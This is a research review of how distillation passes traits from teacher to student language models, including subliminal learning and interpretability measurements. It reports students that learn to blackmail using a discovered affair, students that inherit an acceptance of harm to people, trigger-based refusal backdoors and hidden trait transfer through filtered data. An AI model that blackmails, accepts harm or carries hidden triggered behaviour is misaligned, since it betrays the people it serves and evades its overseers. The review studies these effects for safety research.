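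To test whether distillation narrows the range of authors a pretrained student can predict, researchers could measure the average log-probability it assigns to new text by many kinds of author, before and after distillation. That average would fall if the student became much worse at predicting some of those authors, even if its top choices remained well calibrated. Scoring each kind of author separately, with and without a description of the author in the prompt, would help distinguish a general loss from a change in which kind of author the model predicts by default.

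## Training experiments on the transfer of personality traits

A persona includes a name, a writing style, opinions and habits. Under the persona selection model, these could transfer as a set, including traits that never appear in the training answers. Alternatively, each trait may transfer or fail to transfer for separate reasons. To find out, researchers have trained student models on a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, then tested the students for traits that those answers do not obviously display.

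### Students that claim to be Claude

*model self identification could be subliminally transferred* first tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's name. The researchers collected several well-known models' answers to 1,000 everyday prompts and dropped any example that mentioned an AI model or its developer. They fine-tuned open models on the remaining answers and asked them questions such as "who do you work for lol".

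The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 identified itself as Claude in 2.8 per cent of its replies after training on human-written answers, and in 52.8 per cent after training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4. Training on answers by GPT-4o raised the share of replies in which it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers think recent pretraining data contains so much chatbot text that a base model can recognise the style and associate it with the name such a speaker uses. When they had another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of three student models.

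*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found that students reproduced their own teacher's characteristic sentence patterns when they answered new prompts.

Distillation can transfer part of a persona, such as the teacher's name, without transferring the teacher's opinions. Training on Sonnet's answers raised the rate at which a large Qwen 3.5 assistant claimed to be Claude from 4.0 to 40.3 per cent. The researchers then asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude hedged every time. However, this student already had views on China from its own post-training, was trained on only 1,000 of Sonnet's answers, and claimed to be Claude less than half the time. Heavier distillation might have changed its opinions too.

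### Three of Gemini's traits

In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published experiments on three "hereditary traits" of Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's models. The team had found that removing examples of an unwanted trait from SFT data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the trained model. It measured the three traits as follows:

- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents dated 2026, and a judge model counts how often it doubts that the year is really 2026.
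- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model handles a company's email and discovers an affair that it could use as leverage.
- **Negative emotion.** The tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the intensity of the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

To find where the traits came from, the team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. The first set kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers for the second, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote those for the third and fourth. The team then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. Because the base model and prompts were the same each time, the answers must explain any large difference between the results.

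Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original answers. Across the three single teachers, the students' scores also rose and fell with their teachers', though the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers did.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, but changing the teacher had no significant effect on it. The base model also mattered, as the Gemini base showed more negative emotion after training on Olmo's data than the Olmo base did after training on its own SFT data.

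This is why the team doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" variable controls the student's persona. If the student had inferred from the text that it was Gemini, all three traits should have been stronger when Gemini wrote the answers. The student could still have inferred several separate features of the writer, each linked to different traits. Olmo's prompts may also give a teacher few occasions to show frustration, which would leave the student few examples of it to learn from.

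### Swapping answers and deleting prompts

The team next mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's original ones. When it randomly chose which model's answer to use for each prompt, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, and blackmail rose faster.

It then chose prompts by their content. In one test these were the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date, and in another the 540 for which either answer involved role play. The date prompts largely determined date confusion, and the role-play prompts largely determined blackmail:

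| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's original | Present |
| Olmo's original | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |

The last row shows that these prompt sets are not necessary for the traits, although the team calls them both sufficient and necessary. When the team deleted the prompts, the other 9,000 or so Gemini answers were still enough to produce each trait, and the student seems to have generalised from them. Olmo's answers to the prompts removed each trait by showing the student a different way to respond, which it didn't have when the prompts were deleted.

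The team thinks that Gemini tends to role-play, and that a student that learns this tendency will also play the blackmailer. If so, a filter that looks for blackmail would miss the examples that matter most. Many other subsets also affected blackmail. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, on which at least one of the two models refused, were enough to increase blackmail. Apart from the date prompts, no subset changed date confusion by more than its size would predict.

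Related traits may often transfer together in this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers that each preferred one of 30 colours and found strong transfer between similar colours. A student could therefore inherit a group of related traits without the whole persona.

A model can also score low on blackmail because it is not capable enough to blackmail anyone. The finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other students did, and was also the least likely to use it after noticing it. The teacher therefore affected both how often the student noticed the opportunity and how often it then used it.

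### Seven explanations for failed filtering

The team had started with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. One was subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data with no visible connection to it. Anthropic reports that this happens only when teacher and student share a base model. The experiments count against several of the seven:

| Explanation | Result of the experiments |
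|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different initial parameters |
| The student recognises itself as Gemini and adds what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers what kind of assistant would write such answers, and that kind has the trait | Still possible |
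| The prompts do not show how to behave in the test, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
| Some prompts bring out the trait whoever answers them | Possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data could change it | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

Two explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail. The student may learn the trait from mild examples that the filter missed, or it may infer from the answers what kind of assistant wrote them. These are hard to separate because an answer that sounds slightly unsure of the date is both a mild example of the trait and evidence about the writer. Stricter filtering should weaken the trait if a limited number of mild examples are responsible, but it should make little difference if the student draws its inference from the teacher's answers as a whole.

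### A replication with open models

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiments with openly available models and tried stricter filtering. In each experiment, a teacher answered about 20,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT distribution, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers.

The experiment on negative emotion used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model known for expressing despair when it fails, as the teacher and the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B as the student. The researcher had a judge model score the training examples and removed the 1,011 that showed even slight negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale, higher than a student trained on Llama's answers. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 examples but lowered the average only to 0.63, which was within the variation between runs. Of the extra examples removed,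 93 per cent had never scored above 2, so most were borderline cases.

This is evidence against the idea that a few mild examples carried the trait, though some examples may have been too mild for the judge to detect. The trait was also much weaker in the student than in the teacher. Most of the student's emotional replies had low scores, although one student that trained for longer on filtered data wrote "I am losing my mind".

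When the researcher also removed every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as negative. By contrast, the Qwen model that claimed to be Claude had adopted its teacher's name but not its opinions.

These results differ from Google DeepMind's, where the teacher did not significantly affect negative emotion. The prompts came from the same source, so they can't fully explain the difference. The replication deliberately used an unusually negative teacher, and its student may have been less prone to negative emotion before training.

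The teacher in the blackmail experiments was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario with an explicit conflict of goals. The trait did not transfer to the Qwen base model, which blackmailed in 0 to 1 per cent of trials. It did transfer to Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter assistant from Nvidia, whose blackmail rate rose from 4.7 to 25.8 per cent. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts barely changed that rate, which was then 26.2 per cent. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen assistant that rarely blackmailed cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. Google DeepMind's central result therefore holds for a different teacher and student.

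The third trait was censorship. The teacher, the assistant version of Qwen 3.5 9B, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts it was asked about, on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1 per cent before training and about 35 per cent afterwards. A filter for China-sensitive content had removed only 4 of the 20,000 examples, so the bias must have come from answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible.

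The researcher then added 660 new prompts about China. Training the student on Qwen's answers raised its denial rate to 48 per cent, while training it on an honest teacher's answers lowered the rate to about 5 per cent. The untrained Llama model is a poor baseline, because a base model may not answer a question directly enough to deny anything. The censored teacher's effect is large even when measured from the honest teacher's rate of about 5 per cent.

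### A teacher's attitude to harm

Gemma and Qwen differ from other teachers in many ways. To isolate a single trait, Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B. They trained both on 22 short scenarios, one towards endings that accept harm to people and the other towards endings that avoid it. The two versions remained about equally good at exams and following instructions.

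The original model and both versions then answered science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly, so the students trained on correct answers to identical questions, with no harmful requests among them. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm, in per cent:

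| Model and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sequence distillation | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, sequence distillation | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy distillation | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, on-policy distillation | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

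The two altered teachers differ by 31.4 percentage points. With sequence distillation, the Qwen students differ by 27.7 points and the students from IBM's Granite family by 23.5. The students therefore picked up most of the difference in attitude, in both directions, from answers to science questions. Part of the change is general caution, because students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to take the practical option when only property was at risk.

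With on-policy distillation, the differences shrank to 7.4 and 9.1 points but remained statistically significant. For Qwen, almost all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misaligned behaviour transferred more strongly under on-policy distillation than under SFT, the opposite of Tang and Yen's result. The results may differ because their students started from the same model as the teacher, whereas Tang and Yen's started from different models than their teacher. In both studies, a trait passed to students that had never trained on the teacher's text.

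The attitude to harm did not consistently affect whether students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen take this as a sign that distillation passes on the targeted trait more reliably than a general change in safety. However, the teachers did not differ significantly on refusals, so the students had no clear difference to inherit. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a student would inherit the attitude without the change in refusals from a teacher that had both.

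The strength of the effect also depended on the pair of models. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of a Mistral model that differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers did, but the students' attitudes shifted less. The three Granite students barely differed from one another.

To find what carried the trait, the researchers looked for tokens where the two teachers' top predictions differed. These made up about 2 per cent of the tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Excluding them from training cut the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random tokens did not consistently reduce the difference. Having another model paraphrase every answer did not remove it.

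Writing style alone is unlikely to explain such transfers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined teachers that had an unsafe habit and also wrote unusually short plans. Students of control teachers, which wrote in the same style but lacked the habit, stayed close to normal in multi-turn tests.

Later training with DPO reduced the inherited attitude but did not remove it. Tang and Yen applied DPO with general safety examples to students of the harm-accepting and original teachers, and every student then avoided harm more often. The difference between the two Granite students fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points, but the difference between the Qwen students fell only from 14.6 to 12.8. SFT on safety examples instead reduced harm avoidance to below 8 per cent in all four students.

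SFT can remove an inherited trait when its examples directly address that trait. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models a bias towards the opinions of one US political party. A second round of SFT with roughly balanced answers to the same survey questions removed even an extreme bias, whereas DPO with balanced answers changed the models little. Like the 660 honest answers about China, the balanced SFT examples supplied new answers on the subject in question.

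### A finance model that stayed uncensored

In July 2026, CTGT, a company that sells specialised AI models, reported a clear failure of censorship to transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning with help from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then tested for censorship with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about a sensitive Chinese topic with one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor. Four judge models scored every answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more censorship.

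On the 76 pairs about core political topics, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese questions than on the matching ones. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.4 for the student. Because the questions came in pairs, a model that avoided all difficult subjects equally would have had no gap. The result is good evidence that this student did not become selectively censored.

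The training was much lighter than in the experiments where traits transferred. Gorlla, posting as cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, explains that the method inserts a hint where the student makes a mistake and trains the student on the next 100 tokens of the corrected solution. A reader quoted the company's figures of 220 training prompts and 176 on-policy examples. If each example contains one correction, the student learned from about 17,600 tokens per pass through the data. The replication used complete answers to 20,000 prompts.

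A second comparison suggests that the student took very little from DeepSeek. A version of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected solutions, with no outside teacher, did as well as the student on the financial test. The gain in skill therefore came from the corrections and did not depend on which model wrote them.

Several readers objected that training on finance was unlikely to transfer political censorship in the first place. The authors replied that they wanted to test whether a trait passes through unrelated data, and that companies usually distil for narrow purposes like this one. The result is reassuring for a bank with a similar project, but it is weak evidence about general distillation. Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, overstates the result, because GPT-OSS did not have DeepSeek's censorship to begin with.

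### A refusal that needs a trigger

Some traits may fail to transfer because the teacher's ordinary text shows no sign of them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad property with a very narrow one. For the broad property, they trained teachers on exam questions, which improved their scores on those exams. For the narrow one, they trained other teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise.

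The students and their teachers came from the same model families, Qwen and Gemma. The students were trained on 3,000 general questions or 3,000 number sequences, using either sequence or logit distillation. None of this data came from the exams or showed a triggered refusal.

Sequence distillation passed on some of the teachers' exam knowledge but not their refusal of requests containing a trigger. Training on answers to general questions raised the four students' average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent. The teachers refused 99.6 per cent of requests with a trigger, while the students refused 2.2 per cent before sequence distillation and 1.7 per cent after it. After logit distillation, the students refused an average of 20.5 per cent, and 85.5 per cent in the most successful case.

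Without the trigger, this teacher answers requests almost exactly as a normal one does, so a student trained only on sampled text has almost nothing to learn the refusal from. The teacher's full probabilities, however, can include a slightly raised chance of refusing that never appears in the text. In the most successful case, the trigger was a combination of common words such as "name" and "many". These words also occur in the training questions, which probably exposed the students to part of the trigger.

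The evidence that number sequences can transfer exam knowledge is mixed. On GPQA, sequences from a teacher with no exam training raised the smallest student's score by 2.0 points, and sequences from the exam-trained teacher raised it by 3.5, a difference of three questions. The difference was larger on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, where the scores were 47.4 and 56.3 per cent respectively. Most of the experiments were run only once.

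The broad property in this comparison was knowledge, so the study does not directly show that broad personality traits transfer more easily than narrow ones. Blackmail, like the triggered refusal, appears only in unusual situations, yet it transferred through ordinary answers, probably because it depends on a wider habit of role play that many of those answers displayed. The researchers had trained the triggered refusal, by contrast, to have no connection with anything else the teacher did.

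### Model family, prompts and starting point

Traits can pass between model families, so a difference in family does not explain why the finance student did not pick up its teacher's censorship. Gemma's traits passed to Qwen and Nemotron, and Qwen's passed to Llama and Granite. Liu and colleagues also found that group opinions passed from Llama teachers to Qwen and OLMo students through data with no opinion questions. A shared family was not enough for transfer either, since the triggered refusal did not pass through sampled text between models of the same family.

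Traits may still transfer more strongly between related models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits transferred much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the only student to reproduce the full order of the three Mistral teachers was also a Mistral model.

Narrow prompts are a more plausible reason, but they do not block transfer completely. Tang and Yen's student models learned an attitude to harm from science and reasoning questions, which are about as remote from it as finance is from Chinese politics. Askin and colleagues separated the prompts' influence from the teacher's by keeping the teacher fixed and changing the prompts, for example to mathematics problems. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined the subjects and tasks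 where the misalignment was strongest. On this evidence, finance prompts would weaken the transfer of censorship but might not prevent it.

The amount of teacher text probably also matters. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that several traits in one teacher compete, and that more data can make the initially weaker ones visible in the student. The finance experiment used both narrow prompts and very little text, so it cannot show which of the two protected the student. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's full answers to the 20,000 Olmo prompts would test whether either is needed for that protection.

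The student's post-training seems to protect some traits and not others. Two base models adopted a teacher's name much more readily than their assistant versions did, perhaps because developers had trained the assistants to state their own names. Blackmail transferred to the Nemotron assistant but not to the Qwen base model. Post-training alone cannot explain that difference, because Google DeepMind's student was also a base model and did learn to blackmail.

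Size is another possible explanation, since Nemotron has about 13 times as many parameters as the Qwen model. A small student might be unable to carry out the blackmail, although the Qwen student did engage with the scenario. In one trial it read the emails about the affair, labelled them "Personal - Ignore" and sent a colleague a warning about company strategy.

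## Measurements inside distilled models

In the experiments so far, researchers evaluated students by what they wrote. Researchers can also examine a model's activations and the probabilities it gives to text that another model wrote. These measurements help show whether distillation changes most of a model or adds a new behavior and leaves the rest mostly the same.

The studies below of shared features, backtracking and sentence origins examined distilled reasoning models. Subliminal learning also involves distillation, but under different conditions from those developers usually use to make reasoning models. The studies of the Assistant Axis and of Qwen3-32B's persona examined ordinary assistants, so they apply to distilled models only by analogy.

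### Features in two models at once

Interpretability researchers often describe an activation vector as a sum of features, each of which is a direction that stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or a correction. A crosscoder is a small network that finds one list of features for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models, and the crosscoder turns each pair of activation vectors into a set of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then has to rebuild both vectors from those strengths. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If a is a model's activation, â the crosscoder's reconstruction, f a feature's strength and d its direction, training minimises

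Σ |a − â|² + Σ f (|d_start| + |d_student|),

where the first sum covers the two models and the second covers the features. The second term makes long directions costly. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild one model's activations, its direction for that model shrinks towards zero. The ratio

|d_student| / (|d_start| + |d_student|)

is therefore near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, near 1 for one found only in the student and near 0 for one found only in the starting model.

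Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on DeepSeek's Qwen students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 200 million tokens of general text, and took activations from the middle layer. Most features had a ratio of about 0.5, meaning the base and distilled models represented them about equally strongly, and the number of features fell exponentially towards either extreme. Distillation had left most of the features at that layer in place.

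One feature unique to the students was active on text about a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and another on text about checking a result. Baek and Tegmark removed features that were active on such words and had longer directions in the student than in the base model. The students became much less likely to write the words, while the base models hardly changed. This difference is partly due to how the features were selected, because removing features with longer directions in the student was bound to affect the student more.

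Adding features gave more direct evidence. One student, asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3, answered 6 in 289 words. When the researchers added the self-reflection feature, the student wrote 970 words and settled on 4. Adding a feature linked to words such as "therefore" shortened another solution from 842 words to 461. These are single examples, but adjusting a base model's own features in the same way did not make it correct itself more.

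The 14-billion-parameter student differed most from its base, and Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger students may develop more features of their own. However, that student started from a general base model, while the two smaller ones started from mathematics models, which may already have had some of the features that students learn from the traces. The larger difference could therefore come from the student's size, its starting point, or both.

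### An old signal with a new effect

A behaviour can be new in the student and still depend on something the base model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this to be true of backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, in R1-Distill-Llama-8B (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*).

The researchers ran the student's traces through both the student and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the student backtracked, and subtracted the average activation over the traces. The difference is a steering vector, a direction that can be added to a model's activations while it generates text.

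The vector from the base model made the student write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and worked about as well as the vector from the student itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already computed a signal that precedes backtracking in the student, and distillation trained the student to backtrack in response.

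The vector does not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely, but it is only one part of the mechanism, because the signal is often present when the student carries on and sometimes absent when it backtracks. Ward and colleagues examined only one student.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) provides the main evidence that distillation does more than redirect existing abilities. In its experiments, a base model wrote the text while steering vectors triggered particular kinds of reasoning. This reproduced the behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning well, but not fully that of DeepSeek's distilled models or QwQ-32B. The paper concludes that distilled models learn or substantially refine their reasoning mechanisms during training. The steering vectors may also have been too crude to bring out everything the base model could do.

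Two other results are relevant by analogy, since neither isolates distillation. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that base and reasoning models at the size of Qwen3-0.6B disagree markedly on about 8 per cent of output tokens. Letting the reasoning model choose a small number of tokens recovered much of its advantage. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) brought a base model close to its reinforcement-trained counterpart by fixing the first two tokens of its answer. Changing very few of a model's token choices can therefore greatly change what it writes.

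### Where each sentence came from

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had three distilled models answer new mathematics questions from AIME 2024 and science questions from GPQA-Diamond. To trace individual sentences, they fed each answer to the student, its teacher and its starting model, and calculated how likely each model was to write each sentence at that point. They calculated a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities.

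The researchers sorted sentences by comparing the three figures. If all three were within 0.1 of one another, the sentence counted as shared. Otherwise it counted as the teacher's or the starting model's if one of them gave it a clearly higher probability than the other. If those two roughly agreed but the student differed, it counted as boosted, meaning that distillation had usually made an existing option more likely. The cutoff for a clear difference was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and test. With a cutoff of 0.15, four made-up sentences would come out as follows:

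| Teacher | Starting model | Student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Starting model |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Boosted |

On average, more than 70 per cent of sentences were either the teacher's or boosted. The starting model was about as likely as the teacher to write a boosted sentence, so these sentences cannot all be credited to the teacher. Boosted sentences contained more checking and changes of approach than shared ones, which suggests that distillation strengthened habits the starting models already had.

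The teacher's sentences were most common at the beginning of an answer, where the student analysed the question and planned. Boosted sentences became more common within a few steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the early peak to the teacher's tendency to plan first. Another likely reason is that the starting model's predictions were based on the student's answer up to that point. After a page in DeepSeek-R1's style, even a base model can predict more of the same, so a late sentence labelled as boosted may be one that the starting model would never have produced by itself.

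In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, almost everything after about 4,000 tokens was attributed to the teacher. This is weak evidence about inheritance, because the student's starting model predicts badly beyond about that length. The other two students, whose starting models could handle longer text, showed no such change.

Liu and colleagues checked their method by replacing the real teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-OSS-120B in the comparison. Fewer sentences then counted as the teacher's and more as the starting model's, which supports the method. They also compared the probabilities that a student and its real teacher gave to the teacher's own answers. These probabilities differed only slightly more on new questions than on the training questions.

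In the two smaller students, correct answers contained more of the teacher's sentences than incorrect ones did. The researchers then trained new students on the trace with the most teacher sentences for each question. Their average scores were 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than those of students trained on randomly chosen traces. Much of this gain may be due to trace length. In one comparison, the average score was 56.2 with random traces, 57.9 with the longest traces and 58.7 with the traces that had the most teacher sentences.

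A student's reasoning thus stays close to its teacher's on mathematics and science questions it has not seen. But those subjects dominated its training, and the study did not trace sentences in letters, stories or answers given in another character's voice.

### How number sequences carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy came to favor owls too. The effect mostly disappears when the two models start from different base models, so the numbers can't be carrying a signal that works on every model.

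Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with two vectors:

teacher's vector = average activation with the owl prompt − average activation with a neutral prompt

student's vector = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before it

The owl prompt acts much like a steering vector. It shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which makes the teacher mention owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but not the changes to the numbers. A copy of the same model can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it a liking for owls. The direction's effects on numbers depend on the model's parameters, so they would be different in a different model.

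Several tests support this account. As students trained, their vectors became more similar to the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model produced the trait, and undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, its students picked up almost none of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In a test of 16 animals, steering could not make Qwen prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and preferences for these four also failed to transfer through numbers.

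The model-specific part also appeared in the predictions. Steering Qwen with its own vectors helped it predict numbers that a steered Qwen had written, but steering Olmo 3 with its own vectors for the same traits made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. The experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the figure was 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 at rank 32 and 10.3 at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters, the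 effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer with full training, although students sometimes still learned a weaker version of the vector.

The trait also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that identified it as ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent when the prompt identified it as Qwen. In another student, switching off the added parameters only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. With the same parameters, a trait can therefore be very strong in one context and nearly absent in another.

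Developers usually distil reasoning models by training all the parameters on text from a different, larger model, so subliminal learning in this strict sense is unlikely there. It is more plausible in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt, as in the owl experiment. The evidence does not cover every kind of fine-tuning, though. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

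### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues (January 2026), looks for a direction that captures a whole persona, rather than a single preference as the owl vector does. The paper studies Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. After a judge model had removed answers that were not in character, the researchers averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference

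average activation as the default Assistant − average activation over all the roles.

The researchers also looked for the directions along which the roles varied most, without using the Assistant's answers. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default Assistant lay almost at the professional end. This direction closely matched the Assistant Axis.

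Something like this axis already exists in base models. When the base version of Gemma read the assistant version's role-play answers, its activations varied along nearly the same directions as the assistant version's. Adding the axis to two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to" made the speakers in the completions more like therapists and consultants, and fewer of them described a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to select and add to a kind of helpful human character already present from pretraining, as the persona selection model predicts.

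To see how far the Assistant drifts, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions tended to bring models back towards their default. After one prompt had made Qwen play an insider-trading broker, a series of requests for explanations returned it to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

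Models that had drifted further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. To limit drift, the researchers added enough of the direction to bring a model back whenever its position on the axis fell below a set point. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

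The study did not distill any of its three models into a reasoning model, so it cannot show whether heavy distillation ties a model more closely to one persona. But one of the three, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is the starting model for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so researchers could test both with the same 275 roles. If distillation fixes a model in one persona, role prompts should shift the distilled model's activations less than the starting model's.

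### Predicting Qwen or being Qwen

A persona's position on an axis doesn't show what produces the persona. The network might be predicting what the Assistant would say, as a base model predicts any character, or it might have become the Assistant.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by giving the persona a false belief while also training the network on the correct fact. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents reporting, for example, that a certain enzyme needs lipoic acid and that Qwen3 wrongly denies this. If the network is predicting what Qwen would say, it should repeat the error when its system prompt calls it Qwen and answer correctly when the prompt calls it Claude. If it is simply an honest assistant, it should answer correctly under both prompts.

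For most harmless errors, the model repeated the false claim more often as Qwen than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen. It adopted the false belief much less for dangerous errors, such as the claim that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen held the belief but still answered correctly.

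In another test, the researchers taught the model about real events from 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model that accurately predicted Qwen's behaviour would decline to answer questions about those events. This model declined 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the prompt called it Qwen, 2 per cent when the prompt called it Claude and 17 per cent when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen. The persona's answers mostly drew on whatever the network had learned.

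The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves partly like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen. The model may have behaved like a predictor only because it read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role. They propose training the identity into the model and repeating the test without a system prompt.

The test did not include a distilled student. A version for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could use invented documents about DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. If the student began to make those mistakes when prompts didn't mention DeepSeek, that would suggest it was still predicting its teacher.

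## Tests of how far a model can still be steered

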